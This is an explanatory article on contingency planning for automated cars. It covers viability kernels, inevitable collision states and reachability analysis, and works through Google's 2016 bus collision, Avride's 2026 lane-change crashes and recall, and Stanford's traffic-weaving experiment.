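# Contingency planning for autonomous vehicles: keeping a viable fallback when another road user may not yield

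## Merging when the other driver may not yield: the problem and its terms

Contingency planning means controlling an automated car so that it always has a safe alternative if things go badly. The "automated car" here is the vehicle whose planner is under discussion, which technical papers call the ego vehicle. It needs a safe alternative whenever its progress depends on another road user yielding, that is, slowing, waiting or moving so that the car can go first. This happens when the car merges onto a motorway, changes lanes or turns across oncoming traffic.

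*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) treats merging as a problem of missing information. Good sensors can measure the position and speed of the vehicle alongside, but not whether its driver will let the car in. In heavy traffic, a large enough gap may not exist until the driver behind makes one, either willingly or because the merging car forces them to. Lane-change crashes account for 12% of all crashes and $32.9 billion of damage a year in the US government statistics the paper cites.

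A car on a motorway slip road is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its lane ends in 120 m, and another vehicle is beside it in the lane it has to join. The car's nominal plan, meaning the manoeuvre it will complete if others behave as expected, is to move over once the other vehicle slows down. The other vehicle may not slow down, perhaps because its driver has not seen the car, or has seen it and chooses not to yield.

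The possibility that the other driver will not yield is a contingency, a foreseeable event that would make the nominal plan unsafe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes contingencies as "known unknowns". Designers know in advance what form the event will take, but not when or whether it will happen. The review separates contingencies from small continuous errors such as sensor noise. A planner can absorb noise with a margin, but it needs a different manoeuvre depending on whether the other driver yields.

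### The ways out and how long they last

A fallback is an alternative manoeuvre the car can still carry out if the contingency occurs. On or near a slip road, there are four possible fallbacks, which have quite different requirements.

The car can drop back and join behind the neighbour. This requires a gap behind that vehicle, which again depends partly on another driver, and it takes a lot of road. Suppose the car has to fall back 20 m relative to the neighbour, which holds 20 m/s. The car can do this by braking at 2 m/s² for 3.2 s and then accelerating at the same rate for another 3.2 s, which returns it to the speed of the traffic. With a 0.3 s delay at the start, the manoeuvre uses about 112 m of the 120 m available, so the car has to begin almost at once.

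The merging vehicle can stop before the lane ends. This requires enough road and working brakes, and any vehicle following it on the slip road must stop too.

In an ordinary lane change, the car can fall back by returning to its original lane, because that lane continues. The space it left must still be empty, though, and a following driver may have moved into it. On the slip road, returning only puts the car back in a lane that is about to end.

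Finally, the car can give up the manoeuvre and take another route. A car waiting to turn across traffic can often drive straight on if its lane permits this and the road ahead leads somewhere useful, but a car on the slip road has no other route to take.

Stopping is the fallback that depends least on other people. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it halts, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 4 m/s², the car on the slip road needs 6 m + 50 m = 56 m. It can hold its speed for another 64 m, or 3.2 s, and still stop in time. The point of no return for a fallback is the last moment at which the car can still carry it out.

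If braking is instead 2 m/s², with the road, speed and neighbour unchanged, the stopping distance becomes 6 m + 100 m = 106 m. The stop then remains available for only 14 m, or 0.7 s. The guarantee that "the car can always stop" depends heavily on the braking value an engineer has put into the planner, which a wet surface can make wrong. The delay matters less, because each extra tenth of a second of delay takes a tenth of a second off the time available.

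Shetty and colleagues use 4 m/s² as the maximum braking in their calculations and assume that human drivers take between 0.7 and 2.5 s to react. If the car on the slip road can count on braking at only 2 m/s², the point after which it can no longer stop in time comes just as the quickest of these drivers would begin to slow down in response to its indicator.

*A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (Müller and Buchholz, 2019) presents a planner based on the point of no return, a concept from earlier work by Pek and colleagues. The car approaches a main road from a minor one and may merge ahead of the first vehicle, between two vehicles or behind the second. If none of these works, it stops at the yield line. The point of no return lies *v*²/(2*b*) before that line, where *v* is the car's speed and *b* is the hardest acceptable braking.

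Müller and Buchholz pair this point with a point of guaranteed arrival, at which the car is in its new lane, has matched its speed to the traffic and has proper distances in front and behind. The car cannot stop safely between the two points. The planner lets it enter that stretch only if the estimated risk is low enough, and then keeps to the chosen trajectory. The car therefore has a guaranteed fallback during the approach, but relies on its prediction of other drivers between the two points.

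### How a planner looks ahead

A planner is the software that turns a route and information about the surrounding traffic into a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving*, describe a common layered design in which a route planner first picks the roads. A local planner then computes a trajectory over a limited time ahead, called the planning horizon, and a motion controller converts this trajectory into steering and acceleration.

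The local planner predicts where other road users will be and chooses a trajectory that keeps clear of them. The car drives only the first part of this trajectory before the planner takes new measurements and computes a new one. Engineers call this loop receding-horizon control or, when the planner chooses the trajectory by solving an optimisation problem, model predictive control.

A prediction can be a single best guess or a range. When no radio messages from other vehicles are available, Costa and colleagues compute the furthest forward and furthest back that each vehicle could be at every future step, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and penalise trajectories that come near any part of this span. Such a span is a forward reachable set, which contains all the states a vehicle could reach within a given time. If the neighbour on the motorway can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate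 at up to 2 m/s², its possible positions span 3 m after one second and 27 m after three.

A planner that keeps out of all 27 m is safe against everything the neighbour might do within those limits. But it is also conservative, meaning that it rejects many merges that would have been safe. Shetty and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that never leaves the garage.

Reachable sets can also be computed backward from an outcome, such as a collision. A backward reachable set contains all states from which that outcome can be forced. Stanford's lane-swapping experiment used one to keep an escape route open.

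### Why a clear horizon is not enough

A trajectory can be free of collisions up to the planning horizon and still leave the car unable to stop in time. Suppose a car on the slip road is travelling at 20 m/s with 61 m left before the end of the lane, which the planner treats as a wall. Braking is limited to 4 m/s² and the horizon is 3 s. Holding 20 m/s for 3 s takes the car 60 m, so the planner accepts the plan. After the first half-second, the car has 51 m left but needs 56 m to stop.

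The planner still detects no problem, because braking for the next 3 s, with the 0.3 s delay, takes the car about 45 m without a collision within the horizon. At the end of that plan, the car is moving at 9.2 m/s with less than 6 m of road ahead. Without a gap to merge into, the car was already certain to overrun the lane before the planner approved its second trajectory.

Fraichard and Asama (2004) named this predicament in *Inevitable collision states*. An inevitable collision state is one from which the system will eventually collide whatever it does. The definition accounts for the dynamics of the vehicle and of the obstacles, fixed or moving. The car with 51 m of road left has not hit anything yet, but it is already in such a state if the neighbour keeps the gap closed.

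*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle that cannot avoid a collision because it is travelling at 100 km/h and is two metres from a large wall. The region in front of an obstacle where a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed, because stopping distance does. LaValle distinguishes being in this region from being trapped. A car that has driven into a dead end and cannot back out is trapped, but it is not in an inevitable collision state because it can stand still. The same is true of a car that has stopped at the end of its slip road, though it may wait there a long time.

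Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argues that a longer horizon solves the problem only where nothing else moves. There, a horizon as long as the car's stopping time is enough. On the slip road, with 4 m/s² of braking, that would be 5.3 s, and a planner with that horizon would have detected the wall in time. When other objects are moving, the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. Fraichard gives the example of a robot on a line with an object coming towards it. The robot cannot avoid a collision just by stopping. It has to reverse until it matches the object's speed, and if both start at the same speed, it needs four times its ordinary stopping distance.

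From these observations, Fraichard derives three requirements for safe motion. A robot must account for its own dynamics, the future behaviour of the objects around it, and an unlimited time horizon. Museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had run among crowds without noticeable collisions each failed to meet at least one of these requirements. Fraichard conjectures that people had been avoiding them. A merging car can build up a good record in the same way, as long as other drivers keep making room.

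### Viable states and the viability kernel

The counterpart of an inevitable collision state is a viable state: one from which at least one course of action avoids collision indefinitely, under stated assumptions about others. The word comes from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in the book *Viability Theory* (1991). The set of all viable states is the viability kernel, and a car that stays inside it always has a way out. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, define it as follows:

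Viab_S(K) = { x ∈ K | ∃ u ∈ 𝒰, ∀ t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K }

*S* is the system, here the car with its equations of motion. *K* is the set of permitted states; on the slip road, these are the combinations of position and speed in which the car has not run past the end of the lane or into another vehicle. The car's starting state is *x*. A control *u* is a complete schedule of steering, braking and acceleration from now on, and 𝒰 is the set of all schedules the car can physically carry out. φ(*t*, *x*, *u*) is the car's state at time *t* if it starts at *x* and follows *u*. ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". The kernel contains every permitted starting state from which at least one schedule keeps the car in permitted states for ever.

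Under Fraichard's formal definition, a state is an inevitable collision state if, for every schedule, the car collides at some time. If *K* rules out only collisions, and this definition uses the same model of the car and its surroundings as the definition of viability, each permitted state is either viable or an inevitable collision state.

On a slip road where the lane's end is the only obstacle and the car has no chance of merging, the kernel is given by a single inequality. With *d* metres of lane left and braking of 4 m/s², a car at speed *v* is viable when *d* is at least 0.3*v* + *v*²/8. A horizon check tests whether the car can avoid the lane's end for the next few seconds. The kernel requires that the car can avoid it indefinitely, so it excludes states that the horizon check accepts.

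Real kernels are much harder to compute. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) explains the standard algorithm. It starts with all of *K* and removes every state from which every possible action leads straight out of the set. It then removes any state that now leads only to removed states, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states are the kernel. A computer has to do this on a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Monnet and colleagues, who use boxes instead of grid points to get certified bounds, needed 1 hour 23 minutes for a toy car on a hilly track with just two variables, position and speed.

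A planner that only needs to show that one particular state is viable can do so without computing the kernel. Monnet and colleagues prove that if a set of target states lies in the kernel, then so does every state from which the system can reach the target without breaking the constraints on the way. The system can follow one schedule to the target, then another that keeps it safe from there. A car standing still before the end of its lane is viable, assuming nobody hits it, so one feasible stopping trajectory proves that the car's present state is viable. The test is conservative because it rejects a car that can no longer stop but has an open gap beside it.

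Liniger and Lygeros tested the full kernel on 1:43-scale race cars. Their earlier planner chose the trajectory that made the most progress while staying on the track for the length of the horizon, but that trajectory often ended in a state from which the car could no longer stay on the track. Restricting the search to the kernel prevented this in the model. It also made the planner more than 40 times faster on average, because there were fewer trajectories to examine, and the cars lapped faster in simulation than they did without the restriction.

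On the physical cars, two versions of the controller broke the track limits in 42 and 46 time steps over 200 s of driving, compared with no more than 10 in simulations of the same length. Liniger and Lygeros attribute the extra violations mainly to differences between the cars and the model. A car could end up outside the kernel, and if no neighbouring grid cell was viable either, the controller made an emergency stop.

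*A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) extends this from one car on an empty track to two cars. Each car must still be viable with respect to the track, but that is no longer sufficient, because each can endanger the other. Merging raises the same difficulty. The car can stop before the end of the lane regardless of its neighbour, but past the point of no return, whether a state is viable depends on what the neighbour does.

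### Carrying the guarantee from one plan to the next

The planner makes a new plan several times a second, so a good plan is of little use unless the planner can find another to follow it. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual definition of recursive feasibility, which is that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it has a solution at all later steps. The 3 s planner on the slip road lacked this property.

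The standard remedy is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. One example is the set of states in which the car is standing still before the end of the lane. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* points out that control engineers call such a set controlled invariant, while viability theorists call it a viability domain. The viability kernel is the largest closed viability domain. At the next step the planner can always follow the rest of the old plan and then stay in the terminal set, so at least one solution exists.

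In practice, the condition is often met only approximately. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes controlled invariant sets as extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, so engineers use approximations. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), these approximations generally lack the invariance that made the exact sets useful, so a system inside one may have no action that keeps it there. Engineers commonly let the planner violate the end condition at a heavy penalty, hoping that it can meet the condition again later. The car then always has a plan to execute, but the plan may not be safe.

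Even an exact terminal set depends on what other people do after the plan ends. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a planner that shares the road with human drivers, but the proof requires the explicit assumption that those drivers will not be extremely irrational or deliberately hostile beyond the planning horizon. This seems reasonable for most traffic, but the guarantee still depends on how the driver in the next lane behaves, which is the uncertainty the planner was meant to handle.

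### Acting before or after the other driver's intention is clear

Zheng and colleagues classify all contingency planning methods by whether the contingency is known when the planner acts. Reactive methods step in once the car has observed the other driver's behaviour or inferred it reliably. The car follows its nominal plan until, for example, the other driver has plainly refused to yield, and then carries out a fallback prepared for that case. Proactive methods plan while it is still uncertain whether the other driver will yield. They choose a first stretch of driving that suits either outcome and postpone the commitment.

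Zheng and colleagues count the situation as unresolved as long as the neighbour might still either yield or not, even if one outcome is much likelier. A designer may treat it as resolved above some level of confidence (they use 95% as an example), but any guarantee then depends on that confidence estimate being sound.

Suppose a car on the slip road holds 20 m/s until the neighbour's refusal to yield becomes clear after 4 s. It then has 40 m left and would have to brake at 5.9 m/s² to stop. The assumed limit is 4 m/s², so the car cannot stop in that distance, however promptly it reacts. Zheng and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that a reactive planner cannot prevent a failure that it detects only after the car has entered a state where failure is unavoidable.

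A car that begins by slowing at 1 m/s² keeps its 4 m/s² stop available for 5.0 s instead of 3.2 s. After 4 s it is travelling at 16 m/s with 48 m left, and it needs about 37 m to stop. If the neighbour does yield, the car has lost 8 m of progress and 4 m/s of speed by slowing early, which it must regain before or during the merge.

Proactive and reactive methods can work together. Zheng and colleagues recommend that each continuation in a proactive plan end in a set of states where a reactive safety system can keep the car indefinitely, so that the plan remains sound beyond its horizon. They find that reactive methods dominate for faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor, where the immediate need is to stabilise or stop. To handle uncertainty about other drivers, researchers increasingly use proactive methods, usually a tree of plans that share their first moves.

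Any such plan has a branching time, the moment when the planner assumes the other driver's intention will be clear and it can commit to one continuation. Many planners fix this time in advance, which Zheng and colleagues warn can make a car either too cautious or too slow to respond. On the slip road, a planner with a branching time of 2 s would approve holding 20 m/s, since stopping at 4 m/s² remains possible for 3.2 s. If the neighbour's driver shows no intention until the fourth second, the car will no longer be able to make that stop by the time the intention is clear.

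## Crashes while moving into an occupied lane: Google in 2016 and Avride in 2026

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, steered into the side of a city bus. The car's software had predicted that the bus would yield. No one was hurt. Google's accident report and public statement, along with video from cameras on the bus, make it possible to estimate how late the car could still have stopped.

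### The sandbags and the bus

The car was a Lexus driving itself along El Camino Real, with a test driver at the wheel who could take over. The right-hand lane there is wide enough for two lines of traffic. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), published when Waymo was still Google's car project, engineers had started making the cars hug the kerb before right turns several weeks earlier. Human drivers do this so that traffic behind can pass on the left. But if a car meets an obstacle at the kerb, it has to move back into the line of passing traffic.

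*Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) reproduces the accident report Google filed with the state. Google's self-driving Lexus signalled a right turn into Castro Street and moved to the right of the cars waiting at a red light. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped. When the light turned green, the cars beside it moved off. After a few had passed, the Lexus began to steer back towards the centre of the lane to get around the sandbags.

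The test driver saw a bus approaching in the left mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the Lexus hit the side of the bus. The Lexus was traveling at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s) and the bus at 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

The accident report mentions only the test driver's belief that the bus would yield. Google's public statement added that the software had detected the bus and also predicted that it would yield "because we were ahead of it". Google supposed that the bus driver had expected the Lexus to stay put.

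### How long the Lexus could still have stopped

The nominal plan could work only if the bus yielded. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the gap between the bus and the vehicle ahead was not much more than a car length. If the gap was 6 m and the bus and the vehicle ahead were both travelling at 15 mph, the gap passed the Lexus in 0.9 s. The Lexus could move at most 0.8 m in that time, so it could not enter the gap unless the bus nearly stopped.

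The fallback was much easier. With the 0.3 s delay and 4 m/s² of braking assumed for the slip road, a car at 2 mph stops in about half a second and 0.4 m. Several cars had just driven past the Lexus while it stood at the sandbags, and the bus could have done the same. Waiting would have delayed the Lexus by a few seconds.

The damage suggests that this fallback remained available almost until the collision. The left front of the Lexus struck the right side of the bus, so the front of the bus had already passed without touching it. The Lexus must still have been just outside the bus's path as the front of the bus passed. Its point of no return for stopping therefore came only about half a second before contact, about 2.5 s after the test driver judged that the bus would yield.

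The obvious trigger for the stop was that the bus did not slow down. At a steady 15 mph, the bus would have been about 20 m from the point of contact when the test driver made that judgement. A bus driver who decided then to let the Lexus in and took one second to react would have had to brake at about 1.7 m/s² to stop before that point. Half a second after braking began, the bus would have been travelling about 2 mph slower, which the car's radar could have measured. The Lexus would still have had a full second before its point of no return.

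A bus driver who took 2.5 s to react, the slowest case Shetty and colleagues allow for, would have begun to brake only as the Lexus reached its point of no return. The safer rule is therefore to stop by the deadline unless the bus has visibly begun to slow. This rule would sometimes stop the car for a bus that was about to yield, but an unnecessary stop at walking pace beside a kerb would do little harm.

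These deadlines are estimates because they assume both vehicles held steady speeds. The speeds at contact, the three seconds and the software's prediction come from Google. Google did not indicate in either of its accounts whether the car braked at all, or whether the software revised its prediction as the bus came closer. The software could have failed by never revising its prediction or by revising it too late.

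Chris Urmson, who then led the project, gave the Associated Press a partial explanation. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that he believed the Lexus was already moving when the bus started to pass, and quotes him as saying "there was some momentum involved". Physical momentum cannot have mattered much at 2 mph. Urmson may have meant that the manoeuvre was already under way, which would leave open why the car did not break it off. State law required Google to keep the data from the moments around the crash, so its engineers could have checked.

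The test driver was meant to be a further fallback. He was watching the bus and had time to brake, but he did not intervene because he had made the same prediction as the software, that the bus would yield. Human supervisors add little protection against errors they are likely to share.

Google accepted "some responsibility", while the transit agency concluded from the video that the bus driver was not at fault. Google's engineers then ran the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

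This correction makes the car less likely to start such a move in front of a bus, but it does not help when a car or van unexpectedly refuses to yield. To handle those cases, the planner needs a deadline for stopping that applies to any approaching vehicle. Google may have added one among its other "refinements", but its statement describes only the change to the prediction.

### Avride's crashes in Texas

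Avride operates automated Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars, some of them on Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas, with a human operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE26003 into Avride's driving software.

NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. It lists 18 crash reports, three of which share a number. Avride's later recall report cites 21 incidents, reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Neither document explains the difference.

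The investigators had watched video of every crash. Some of the cars had changed lanes into vehicles close beside them or into those vehicles' paths. Others had failed to slow for vehicles ahead or had struck stationary objects. In Avride's *Report 31101-13612*, for example, a car passing a parked pickup clipped the pickup's open door.

Avride's own crash reports describe three of the lane changes. According to Avride's *Report 31101-13616* (2026), a car came up behind a pickup parked in its lane in December 2025 and began to move left, where a van was travelling. The car and the van collided side to side. In the same month, according to Avride's *Report 31101-13624* (2026), a car moving right hit the rear left side of a heavy truck that was driving straight ahead.

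The third crash closely resembles Google's. According to Avride's *Report 31101-14150* (2026), a car in slow traffic in February 2026 began to move left as a pickup drew alongside. The car was travelling at 2 mph when its left front hit the right rear of the pickup, which was mostly past.

The table compares these crashes with Google's. The stopping figures are calculated from the reported speeds, again assuming a 0.3 s delay and 4 m/s² of braking.

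| Crash | Automated car's speed | Where the vehicles touched | Distance and time needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and bus, February 2016 | under 2 mph | car's left front, bus's right side | 0.4 m, 0.5 s |
| Avride and van, December 2025 | 20 mph | car's left side, van's right side | 12.7 m, 2.5 s |
| Avride and heavy truck, December 2025 | 7 mph | car's front right, truck's rear left | 2.2 m, 1.1 s |
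| Avride and pickup, February 2026 | 2 mph | car's left front, pickup's right rear | 0.4 m, 0.5 s |

NHTSA wrote that the cars' performance "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". A merging car can sometimes force a gap in heavy traffic, but only while the other driver still has time to respond. Once a van is alongside, its driver has to react and then brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.6 s to drop back 5 m, so moving over at that point does not work as a request for room.

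The crash reports do not show whether Avride's software failed to detect the vehicles alongside or detected them and predicted that they would yield. They also give only Avride's account of events. In Avride's *Report 31101-14166* (2026), an SUV cut across two lanes to park and hit an Avride car that was pulling away after a pick-up. NHTSA still included that crash among the 16.

### A defect that included the evasive steering

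In August 2026, Avride recalled its driving software on all 223 of its systems. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride submitted on 19 August, the software could under certain conditions steer a car into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance from it. The report's description of the defect includes "abrupt steering adjustments in response to a developing traffic conflict".

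Such a steering adjustment is itself a fallback. The car has detected a conflict and steers to avoid it, but into an occupied lane. A planner therefore has to check a fallback against surrounding traffic as strictly as it checks the nominal plan, which is difficult in an emergency, when little time and few options are left.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 mph towards a vehicle parked in its lane. It needs 12.7 m to stop, so at 15 m it can still brake and wait. At 10 m it can only steer around the obstacle, and if a van fills the next lane, the car is in an inevitable collision state, where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. The planner made its mistake earlier, when it let the car get too close to stop before making sure that the next lane was free. Avride's report on the van crash does not give the distance at which the car began to move over, so it is unclear whether this happened in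 that crash.

Avride attributes the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software may carry out inaccurate lateral manoeuvres "with high confidence". It does not specify what was inaccurate. The software may have misjudged the other vehicle's position or future movement, or the path of the Avride car.

The "high confidence" matters more for contingency planning. Many safeguards act only when the software is unsure, for example by slowing the car or refusing a manoeuvre when an estimate falls below a threshold, so they miss confident errors. Suppose a planner merges whenever it puts the chance of the other driver yielding at 95% or more. If these estimates are sound, it will need its fallback in at most one merge in 20. If drivers yield only 80% of the time, it will need the fallback in one merge in five, and the difference won't show up in its own estimates. Keeping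 a fallback available whatever the estimate protects against this kind of error.

### What Avride changed

Avride released three software updates between 5 January and 26 March 2026. They limited the car's lateral manoeuvres, enforced restrictions on the lane it was moving into, and prevented it from changing lanes when the software identified a potential conflict. Avride finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, so the recall in August was mainly a formal notice of a defect that the company considered already fixed. Avride's safety team did not identify the problem as a defect until 13 August, after reviewing the incidents along with records of near misses and operator takeovers.

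All three changes take effect before the car commits to changing lanes. A car that stays in its own lane can usually slow down or stop there. The drawback is that the changes make the car drive more conservatively.

The ban on lane changes during a conflict works only if the software identifies the conflict, and it may not if it makes a wrong prediction about the next lane with high confidence. The other two limits could still help if they apply regardless of the software's predictions, but the recall report does not give enough detail to tell. The report also does not mention aborting a lane change that has already begun, which some driving software can do. Stopping partway carries its own risk, as in a May 2026 crash in Dallas in which an Avride car stopped during a merge (Avride, *Report 31101-15100*).

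It is also unclear when the fix took effect. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), lists the affected software as versions before the first January update, but the pickup crash happened in February. Avride may not have installed the update on that car by then, or the update may not have been enough. Avride treats the March release as the final remedy.

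### The operator as the last fallback

Every Avride car in the 16 crashes had an operator in the driver's seat. According to the recall report, the cars could move sideways with so little warning that the operator did not have enough time to prevent a collision, whether or not the indicator was on.

Two cars driving side by side in the middle of 3.5 m lanes have about 1.6 m between them. If one steers towards the other with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², they touch after about 1.3 s. An operator who reacted after 0.7 s would still have about 1.1 m in which to steer back, but one who took longer than 1.3 s would react only after the impact.

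Operators also have to recognise that something is wrong. An unsafe lane change begins like a safe one, with the indicator on and the car drifting towards the line. An operator who grabbed the wheel at every lane change would make the automation useless, so most will wait until the error is obvious. Waiting uses up part of the 1.3 s.

Even a prompt reaction may not prevent a crash. In Avride's *Report 31101-13625* (2026), a tow truck stopped abruptly in front of an Avride car pulling away from a traffic light in Austin. The operator braked, but the car hit the truck at a reported 4 mph.

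In July, Avride began rolling out a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision during a lateral manoeuvre. The update had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride aimed to complete it by the end of that month. The warning could give the operator more time to react, provided the software detects the danger that it failed to avoid.

This fallback is also temporary. Koetsier (2026), in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of*, reports that Avride plans to operate fully driverless cars in 2027. Sergei Kirillov, Avride's chief commercial officer, told Koetsier that its cars were approaching or exceeding human performance on some safety measures, but would not disclose figures until the company had collected more data.

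The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026. As of 5 December, the Machine Record's online incident register entry, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, listed nothing after the August recall. NHTSA is also examining failures that the recall does not cover, such as not slowing for stopped vehicles. Avride says its rate of incidents per mile has fallen steadily.

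### An unused stop and an unsafe swerve

Google's Lexus had a good fallback but did not use it. The car was barely moving, had been standing safely seconds earlier, and could have stopped within half a metre. It needed a rule that set a deadline for braking based on what the bus was doing. Better prediction of bus behaviour would have prevented this crash, but such a rule would also cover drivers whom the software misjudges for other reasons.

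Such a rule would not be enough to fix the defect Avride described. When a car responds to a conflict by steering into an occupied lane, the fallback has been triggered as intended, but the fallback is dangerous. Triggering earlier would help only if it left time for a different response, such as braking in the lane. The planner has to confirm that the escape route is clear before relying on it, and keep checking for as long as the nominal plan depends on that route.

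Both faults may be present in the same fleet. At 2 mph, Avride's car could have stopped in about 0.4 m and let the pickup finish passing, so the crash looks much more like Google's than like a failed swerve. Avride's ban on starting a lane change during a conflict would prevent a repeat if the software classified the pickup as a conflict in time. If the car had already begun to move over, it would still need to stop.

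## Stanford's lane-swapping experiment: an escape route against any move by the other car

Google's Lexus moved out because its software predicted that the bus would yield. Researchers at Stanford built a controller meant to stay safe even when such a prediction is wrong. It allows for the other driver doing anything their car is physically capable of, including trying to cause a crash, and tries to keep the automated car in states from which it can still avoid a collision.

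Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, tested the controller on a task they call traffic weaving. Two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as when one car joins a motorway at a junction where another is leaving. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) added more trials and a wall at the edge of the road in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*.

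Stanford's automated car, X1, was a full-size research vehicle weighing almost two tonnes. X1 is steer-by-wire, meaning a computer sets the steering angle electronically. The researchers scaled the original scenario's motorway speeds of about 28 m/s down to about 8 m/s (29 km/h) for the test track.

The other car was virtual in the main trials and a one-tenth-scale model in later ones. A person drove the virtual car with a joystick, and X1's computer received its exact position and speed. The model was a radio-controlled car with a mast on it, also driven by a person, and X1 had to track it with its lidars (laser range sensors). Those trials ran at about 4 m/s, close to the small car's top speed in a crosswind.

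### A slow planner above a fast controller

X1's planner produces a new trajectory about three times a second, or about every 2.7 m at 8 m/s. It uses a probabilistic model of how the other driver will respond, and may edge X1 towards the other car to signal its intentions. The planner balances the distance between the cars against other aims, such as gentle driving, so a dangerous move by the other driver may hardly affect the plan if the model gives it a very low probability.

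Below the planner, a tracking controller converts the trajectory into steering and force commands 100 times a second, or once every 8 cm at the same speed. Leung and colleagues put the safety check at this level so it can respond to a sudden swerve without waiting for a new plan. The check also works with any planner that outputs a trajectory.

### Working backwards from a collision

Leung and colleagues first describe the two cars together using seven numbers: the other car's position ahead of X1 and to its side, its heading relative to X1, its speed, and X1's own forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The cars' location on the road doesn't matter. The collision set, *T*, contains every combination of these numbers in which the outlines of the two cars overlap.

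The next step is to find all the states from which an opponent could force the pair into *T*. This is the avoid set, a backward reachable set:

A(t) = { x̄ | ∃ u_H, ∀ u_R, ∃ s ∈ [t, 0] : x(s) ∈ T }

Time runs from a negative number *t* up to 0, so *t* = −3 means a horizon of three seconds. The cars begin in the relative state x̄ at time *t*, and *x*(*s*) is their relative state at time *s*. The other driver's policy is *u*_H and the automated car's is *u*_R. A state belongs to the avoid set if the other driver has some policy that leads to a collision within the horizon, whatever policy the automated car follows. The states in this set are the inevitable collision states for a car that faces an opponent.

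Leung and colleagues compute the avoid set using a value function *V*. For each relative state, *V* is the smallest distance in metres that will ever separate the two cars if the other driver tries to cause a collision and the automated car tries to avoid one, both acting optimally. A negative value means that the cars' outlines will overlap by that much. The avoid set contains all states where *V* is zero or less.

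Suppose X1 is travelling at 12 m/s, 10 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. Neither can steer, and both can brake at up to 4 m/s². The worst the driver ahead can do is brake fully, which stops that car in 12.5 m. X1 needs 18 m to stop, so if it brakes at the same instant, it stops 4.5 m behind the other car and *V* is 4.5 m. With an initial gap of 5 m, *V* would be −0.5 m, which means the driver ahead could force a collision.

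With steering and seven variables, a computer has to find *V* by working backwards in small steps of time. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, who apply the same theory to a car near its grip limit, give the rule for one step. For two cars, it reads:

V_k(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V_{k+1}(x′) }

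Here ℓ(*x*) is the distance between the cars now, and *x*′ is the state one step later. For every control available to the automated car, the computer finds the other driver's most damaging reply, then picks the control whose worst outcome is best. The value is the smaller of that outcome and the present distance. As the steps become infinitely short, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation for contests between two opposed players. Leung and colleagues run the calculation backward in time until *V* appears to stop changing, so that the result has no time limit.

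Leung and colleagues solved this equation on a grid of almost ten million points. This took about 16 hours on an eight-core processor for the first version and about 70 hours on a slower processor for the extended study. They did this beforehand and stored *V* in a table, so X1 could look up values almost instantly while driving.

### Why the car's ability to react matters

A planner could instead avoid the other car's whole forward reachable set. That is much more restrictive, because the planner has to choose a path in advance that works against every move the other driver could make. The backward calculation includes the automated car's ability to see the move and respond to it.

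In a simple example, two cars travel at 20 m/s, one behind the other, and both can brake at 4 m/s². If the rear car commits to holding its speed for 3 s and must avoid everywhere the front car could be, it needs a gap of 18 m, or 50 m if it commits for 5 s. If the rear car can brake in response, with a delay of 0.3 s, it needs only 6 m, however long the planning horizon is.

The contrast is greater when the cars are side by side. X1 can stay beside the neighbour because it can swerve if the neighbour does. A planner that avoids the whole forward set may find no acceptable path, because within a second or two the neighbour could be almost anywhere in either lane. Leung and colleagues therefore consider forward sets practical only over short horizons, although a group in Munich has used them successfully to verify that a car can stop.

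### Restricting the controls near the edge

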